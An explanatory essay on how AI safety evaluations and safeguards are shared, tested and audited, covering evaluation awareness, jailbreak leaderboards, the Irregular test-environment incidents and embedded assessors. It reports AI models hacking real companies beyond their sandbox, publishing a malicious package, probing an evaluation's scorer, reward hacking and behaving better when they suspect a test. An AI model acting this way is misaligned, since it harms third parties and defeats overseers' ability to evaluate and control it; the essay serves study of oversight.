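A model that notices a test may behave better than it otherwise would. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. In one of the few measurements from 2026, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 and found signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected it was being tested.

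Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 52% of samples, evaluators will record a misbehaviour rate of 4.8%. If it is suspicious in 95%, they will record 0.5%, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. Evaluators could count only the samples in which the model shows no suspicion, but those may be unusual in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without showing it.

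Shared tests are probably easier for models to recognize as tests. When many labs use one scenario, more papers, transcripts and online discussions describe it, and later models learn from that text. Models may also recognize a common harness because it uses the same tool names and instructions each time. This is an inference from how developers train models, and the effect could be small.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model's machine was online. The model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. It reasoned at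 first that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the registry was part of the simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary work, change the scenarios often and monitor what models do after release. Each has a drawback. Monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached users, and a more realistic test of hacking is more dangerous if something goes wrong.

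Behavioural tests still have some value despite these problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about behaviour outside the tested setting. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A model without such a goal has less reason to consistently fake its behaviour for evaluators, though it may still behave more cautiously when it notices them.

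### What attackers learn from a published safeguard

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now a general principle of security, is that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. This matters because an army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole cipher system takes far longer.

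An AI classifier has no exact equivalent of a cipher's key. The company can keep the classifier's weights secret and retrain it after a leak, but the new version will learn from many of the same examples, so knowledge of the old one probably remains useful. An attacker would also have to try an impossibly large number of keys to break a good cipher, whereas a classifier makes mistakes at some rate. If it misses one attack in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%, although the attacker may open another account.

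Peter Swire, a law professor, proposed a more flexible test in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy works best against a first attack. For example, a pit covered with leaves catches the first intruder but fewer of those who follow. Secrecy becomes less useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, but less so if the defender can change the protection between attempts.

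| Condition that weakens secrecy | Classifier on a company's own servers |
|---|---|
| Attackers can try many times | Largely met, unless monitoring stops them |
| Attackers learn from each attempt | Met, because they can see what the model refuses |
| Attackers share what they learn | Met, because many people publish jailbreaks |
| The defender can't change the protection between attacks | Not met, because the company can retrain or adjust it |

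The company therefore gains most by hiding details that users can't see and that it changes regularly. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position because it can't update copies people have already downloaded.

Disclosing a weakness in an AI safeguard also helps defenders less than disclosing one in ordinary software. When researchers publish a flaw in a widely used program together with a fix, thousands of organisations can install the fix. But only the company can repair a classifier that runs on its own servers, so publishing a working jailbreak mainly helps attackers until the company makes the repair. Publishing a safeguard's general design does help defenders, because other developers can use it to build their own protection. By Swire's test, companies have good reason to publish general designs and to keep unrepaired weaknesses confidential.

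A public comparison from July 2026 suggests that a safeguard can withstand widely known attacks. The security nonprofit FAR.AI collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and combined them in new ways, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It made 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons.

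| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Anthropic had already published two classifier designs, yet Claude was one of the two models against which no attack succeeded. Publishing a design evidently doesn't make a safeguard easy to break, at least when the company keeps its training examples and settings private. However, if the 1,500 attacks had been a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. Attackers with more time can also invent new methods, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did against GPT-5.5.

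With the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard that sets out attacks every frontier model should withstand. Developers will train against these attacks, which is the purpose of the standard. FAR.AI itself calls the requirement modest, and a model that fails it is open to methods that other companies already block.

Researchers have often found that an attack developed on one model also works on others. If every company used the same classifier, one discovery could therefore expose them all. Using different protections reduces this danger, but an attacker blocked by one company can then look for a weaker model elsewhere. A common minimum standard that companies meet in different ways deals with both problems better than a common safeguard would.

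Developers also need to agree on which weaknesses are serious enough to keep confidential until someone repairs them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, similar to the one that security teams use for software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that it gives zero to three points for each of four properties:

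- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The forum's scale rates a jailbreak mainly by how much capability it adds beyond the tools and models attackers already have. The scale therefore shares a weakness with the companies' marginal-risk clauses. One capable, poorly protected model could lower the ratings of jailbreaks on every comparable model, and a general decline in safeguards would then look like a series of minor flaws.

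### One evaluator for several labs

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, builds simulated computer networks in which labs test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a startup that the top labs trust. In 2026, models from four of those labs entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests.

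| Company | Model | Date made public | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | 30 July | The models entered three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI | Not named | 4 August | A model broke into a real website |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 August | The model exploited a flaw in an outside service |
| Google | A Gemini model, but not the latest | 18 September | The model entered three companies' systems |

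Anthropic and OpenAI used similar exercises, called capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Both companies' models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

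One scenario involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff checked the name but missed the match. In most runs, the models attacked the simulated company as intended, but a few found the real one. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model mistook the real website for part of the test and used a basic security flaw to break in. Gemini guessed a password in one run. In two others, it searched for the company's name and found other companies' login details in public files, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

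All three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI revealed a separate attack, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude had entered real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known until the review that the test machines were online.

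Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says the companies' disclosures all concern the same issue. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. The accounts are consistent if the common issue was the open internet connection, but in that case the fault extended beyond one scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, raised a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

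*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that these events are better evidence of how labs manage a supplier than of what their models can do. This fairly explains how the models got online, but they behaved differently once there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on. Anthropic's internal model stopped after identifying its target as real, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

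Sharing an evaluator affects whether labs fail together more than how many fail on average. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four labs use four separate evaluators, the chance that at least one lab is affected is about 19%, but the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5%. The expected number of affected labs is 0.2 either way, but when a shared evaluator has a fault, there is no unaffected lab whose results could reveal it.

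Sharing also speeds up repairs. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Irregular could fix the problem once for all its customers, whereas four separate evaluators would each have had to find their own mistake.

The public learned much more slowly. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other customers' models had been involved. Google confirmed its case six weeks later. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not considered the incidents worth disclosing because they had not harmed the hacked companies. Irregular timed its own report to follow its customers' statements and didn't say how many incidents there had been. An evaluator that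 depends on a few large customers has little reason to speak before they do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had a similar problem that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access to make a hacking test more realistic, but had not explained how they could use it. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another lab's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public, so the test of one company's model affected the test of another's. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It also published the number and nature of the incidents, and The Record contrasts this disclosure with Irregular's vaguer account.

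These cases support a common protocol for containment, even if evaluators keep their scenarios different. Anthropic's list of the precautions it missed would be a reasonable start: checking every route to the internet before a test, telling the model which systems it may attack, and watching the logs while the test runs. The company Irregular plans to publish a paper on safe testing, and OpenAI has promised to take part. Independent evaluators should review any resulting rules, because the companies writing them are the ones whose tests failed.

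### Hidden and changing test sets

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep some questions hidden. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime and self-harm. The first full version, released in December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts. Half were for practice, and MLCommons withheld the other half for official grading.

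Comparing a model's results on the two halves also provides a check on its developer. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the withheld ones. With 12,000 prompts in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points, so if the halves are equally difficult, the developer has probably trained too closely on the practice set.

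Hidden questions are much harder for outsiders to examine. Because anyone could read the SWE-bench Pro tasks, an independent auditor could show that many of them were unsolvable. If a similar share of a hidden safety test were ambiguous or wrongly graded, outsiders would see only the scores and have to trust the organisation holding the questions. That organisation can reduce the problem by publishing questions when it retires them, but outsiders would then find faults only after companies had relied on the results.

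Test questions also don't stay hidden from the developer for long, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers. A company that kept its logs could collect the whole set after one test, so the evaluator needs either a promise that the company will delete the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

The model under test may also try to discover how the test works. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Secrecy alone may therefore give a capable model something to look for, so evaluators need to protect the questions and the scorer as carefully as a company protects its own systems.

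Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from any leak. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds questions from recent sources every month. But a score can then change just because the new questions are easier or harder. Evaluators can keep some old questions in each version to measure this, but those are the most likely to have leaked. FAR.AI's method partly avoids this problem by combining known techniques into new attacks, so developers can know the techniques without seeing the exact test.

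In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a more public form of testing, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia. One benchmark measures reward hacking and another prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of reward-hacking tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

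Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. The results give no sign that it favoured its partner Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst against prompt injection, at 94.3%. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". His colleague Nick Winter wants evidence that others can verify and challenge, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Open benchmarks make this easier than AILuminate does, because AILuminate withholds its prompts.

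Once a test is widely known, developers can train for it. The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If each counts equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, close to the 4.1% that Gray Swan reported for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A developer could therefore improve its ranking considerably by training its model not to cheat in a single scenario. Lower cheating rates in later editions will be good evidence of progress only if they also appear on scenarios that developers haven't seen.

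## Ways to share results without handing over safeguards

A developer can let outsiders check a safeguard without letting competitors copy it, as long as the inspectors don't reveal how it works. Labs, evaluators and governments have tried several ways to do this. Engineers can also run a test on a sealed computer, so that neither the developer nor the evaluator sees the other's material.

| Arrangement | Who sees the safeguard | Who sees the result | Who pays | What limits misuse of the access |
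|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings between labs | Its developer; others see only what explains a flaw | The labs that take part | The labs | Contract and competition law |
| Assessors inside a lab | Approved assessors, in part | The lab, its board and, after redaction, the public | Varies; one assessor takes no fee but uses the lab's computing power | Staff vetting, company devices, redaction |
| Government testers | Officials, if the developer agrees | The developer and officials; the public if the agency publishes | Taxpayers | Agreements with the developer and official secrecy |
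| Sealed computer | Nobody new | Whoever the two sides choose | Open to negotiation | Encryption and a fixed list of outputs |

### Warnings between labs

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 allows four labs to warn one another about threats and vulnerabilities. For example, a lab that discovers a jailbreak could describe the method so that the others can try it on their own models. They could then build a defence without seeing the classifier that the first lab uses against it.

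Exchanging warnings keeps the design of a safeguard private, but it does little for a company that can't build a defence by itself, and Felstead found no public sign that the agreement covers countermeasures. So few details are public that outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange warnings. Each year, the forum could publish the number of warnings, how serious they were and how long recipients took to respond, without naming a company or describing an attack. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks would help it report how serious the warnings were.

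A company receives only the warnings that other companies choose to send. A company has little reason to report a failure that would embarrass it, and it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before the public uses it. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and on how its staff respond to warnings, and an evaluator who has only the model can't examine either.

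Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi quotes the announcement at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
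|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
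| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR can sample versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It can also read training transcripts and monitoring records. METR chooses what to look for within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors.

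Apollo has the most ambitious task. A team of six will spend four months on four claims, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement describe them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

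To check the last claim, assessors must examine the company's monitoring, one of the safeguards that labs protect most closely. OpenAI accepts this because it controls what the assessors take away. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's devices and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI reads the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

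Apollo also agreed to publish what it hears from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms give the assessors more freedom than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

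By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

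Records from one training run could support a conclusion about Apollo's first claim, at least for that run. They can't show that no model attempted subversion during internal use, which would require records of how OpenAI's staff used its models. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would still be more useful than a favourable verdict that the evidence didn't support.

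### How much assurance an audit gives

When an outsider audits a lab, readers need to know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors mainly assess a particular system and still rely heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and auditors also examine risks across the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon.

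At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues don't think either level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials.

On this scale, OpenAI's November agreements probably fall between the first two levels. They give assessors access to raw reasoning, training records and unreleased models, which is more than most outside testers see. But each of the four assessments covers a narrow subject, so together they don't amount to a review of the whole company. As thezvi points out, none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

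The paper also suggests ways to protect a company's secrets without weakening an audit. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a stricter nondisclosure agreement, and the others could rely on their account. The company's board would receive the full report, as in Transluce's agreement, and outsiders would receive a redacted one. Companies already share secrets in similar ways with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

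Each conclusion would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, if a developer retrained a classifier in February, a customer should no longer rely on an auditor's approval from January.

Staff at Apollo, METR and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would gain work and influence if auditing became standard. This doesn't make the scale less useful, and the scale would make it harder for a company to exaggerate how thorough a shallow review was.

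### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers don't need a lab's money, and a lab has less reason to fear that they will build a competing product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with both governments, including joint attacks on the company's protections against biological misuse.

The US centre's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, shows what such testers can add. In July 2025 the centre received early access, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the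 computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI learned about a dangerous weakness without revealing much about its protections to competitors.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the parent institute now also runs the centre.

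Two former officials told the news agency the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISSI could use the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. The UK institute continued to publish uncomfortable results in 2026, including unsanctioned actions that models took during its own hacking tests.

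CAISI does little to protect proprietary safeguards by withholding its results. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek, for example, showed how easily a common jailbreak defeated the model's safeguards but didn't reveal how any American company built better ones. National security may justify withholding some details, but it is a poor reason to withhold every overall score.

Neither body depends on a lab's money, but both have relied on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and so still need its cooperation. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if the largest companies also build their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One possible role is working on hazards too sensitive for private firms. Government testers can also repeat a private assessor's test, provided they publish enough for others to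 see whether the results agree.

### Tests in a sealed computer

An evaluator may not want a developer to see its questions, while the developer doesn't want the evaluator to have its model's weights. Confidential computing can protect both. Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. A test could work like this:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may report.
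2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and issues a signed fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they approved.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The program decrypts them only inside the enclave.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

A test result can reveal very little. A test with 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, has 501 possible scores, so a score carries at most about nine bits of information, the equivalent of nine yes-or-no answers. A dishonest developer could submit a model rigged to leak the questions through its scores. But if each question were 100 words long, leaking them all would take tens of thousands of runs, and the two sides can limit how many runs are allowed.

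A score alone is often not enough. METR's high first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, turned out to include runs in which the model had cheated. If an enclave had released only the score, outsiders could not have seen this. Releasing the transcripts would solve the problem but expose the questions and, for a test on weapons, could also reveal dangerous answers.

A second AI model inside the enclave could read the transcripts and report only signs of cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI in a similar way to summarise material too sensitive to share. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely heavily on AI agents to get through the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident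 or missing important details. Such errors would be harder to catch in an enclave, because no person could check the original transcript.

The evaluator must also know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The program can compute a fingerprint of the weights, but the developer still has to prove that its public service runs the same weights with the same safeguards. If the test is meant to measure the developer's classifiers, the developer would need to load those into the enclave too. Both sides have to trust the processor's maker, because a flaw in the chip could expose everything in the enclave.

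Enclaves remain mostly a proposal for frontier models. No leading developer appears to have based a release decision on a test run in an enclave, and the published terms of OpenAI's pilots rely on vetted people, company devices and contracts. Enclaves seem best suited to a fixed exam on hazardous knowledge that a program can mark. They are much less suitable for Apollo's work, which depends on following up unexpected evidence and talking to staff.

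### What governments require or propose

Most of these arrangements depend on a company's consent, but some governments have begun to require outside scrutiny. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's current law only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

A 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, offered an incentive instead. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have good reason to open confidential records to a certifier, but also reason to choose the most lenient one, so such a scheme needs someone to check the certifiers.

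The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find an evaluator. Officials receive a fuller report than the public does.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet decided what an evaluation must include, which companies the law will cover, or how to balance scrutiny against the protection of proprietary models.

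Australia is also considering what regulators may do with information that a company volunteers. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict when the government can use a company's disclosure against it in enforcement. The government's announcement did not mention them, but it has accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. Such protections would make it easier for a company to admit that a safeguard had failed, but if they were too broad, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it first.

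The Paris call of 9 November focuses on results. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive findings (Libnanews, 2026). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. If companies alone decide which results are sensitive, the directory could fill up with good scores. Requiring an entry for every completed test, even if the entry is marked "withheld", would at least show readers which results were missing.

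### Dependence on the lab

Critics of OpenAI's agreements doubt that an assessor can be independent of a company that controls its access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that in a truly independent investigation the company would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The Associated Press notes that labs can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

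Refusing the lab's money solves only part of this problem. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and a workspace. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and a harsh first report could make it harder to negotiate the details, which are not yet settled. Goodfire has a different conflict, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but thezvi thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

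Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor that accepts weaker terms. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. For an auditor that published bad news, this would be better protection than any promise from the company, especially if the law required the company to admit a qualified auditor every year.

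Limits on conversations are another concern, because an employee may know about a problem that appears in no document the company hands over. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

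OpenAI's recent firing of three people who worked on safety could also make other staff afraid to talk candidly to an assessor, whether or not the firings were justified. One of the three was Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings involved inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration.

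Redaction is harder to judge from outside, because a company can have good reasons for it. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers think there is a 20% chance that an employee's account reveals a serious problem. OpenAI would refuse to confirm a true account of a problem 90% of the time, and a harmless account 30% of the time to protect a secret. After a refusal, the chance of a serious problem rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If OpenAI refused 90% of the time in both cases, the chance would stay at 20% and readers would learn nothing from the refusal. Reports of refusals are therefore informative only if a company confirms most harmless facts.

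There is no such signal for the results that Transluce can't publish about internal-only models. Only OpenAI and its board committee will see them, yet Apollo's main argument for working inside labs was that serious problems can arise before release. Delaying publication until a model's release, with an exception for models that are never released, would protect OpenAI's product plans with less harm to the public.

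A company can usually protect a safeguard while still showing it to assessors. If assessors work on company devices, sign nondisclosure agreements and submit their reports for redaction, OpenAI has already limited what can reach a competitor. Narrower access adds some protection, because people remember what they see and may later work for a rival, but it also reduces what the assessment can establish. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the refusals and see whether they mostly concerned trade secrets or evidence that the assessors needed.
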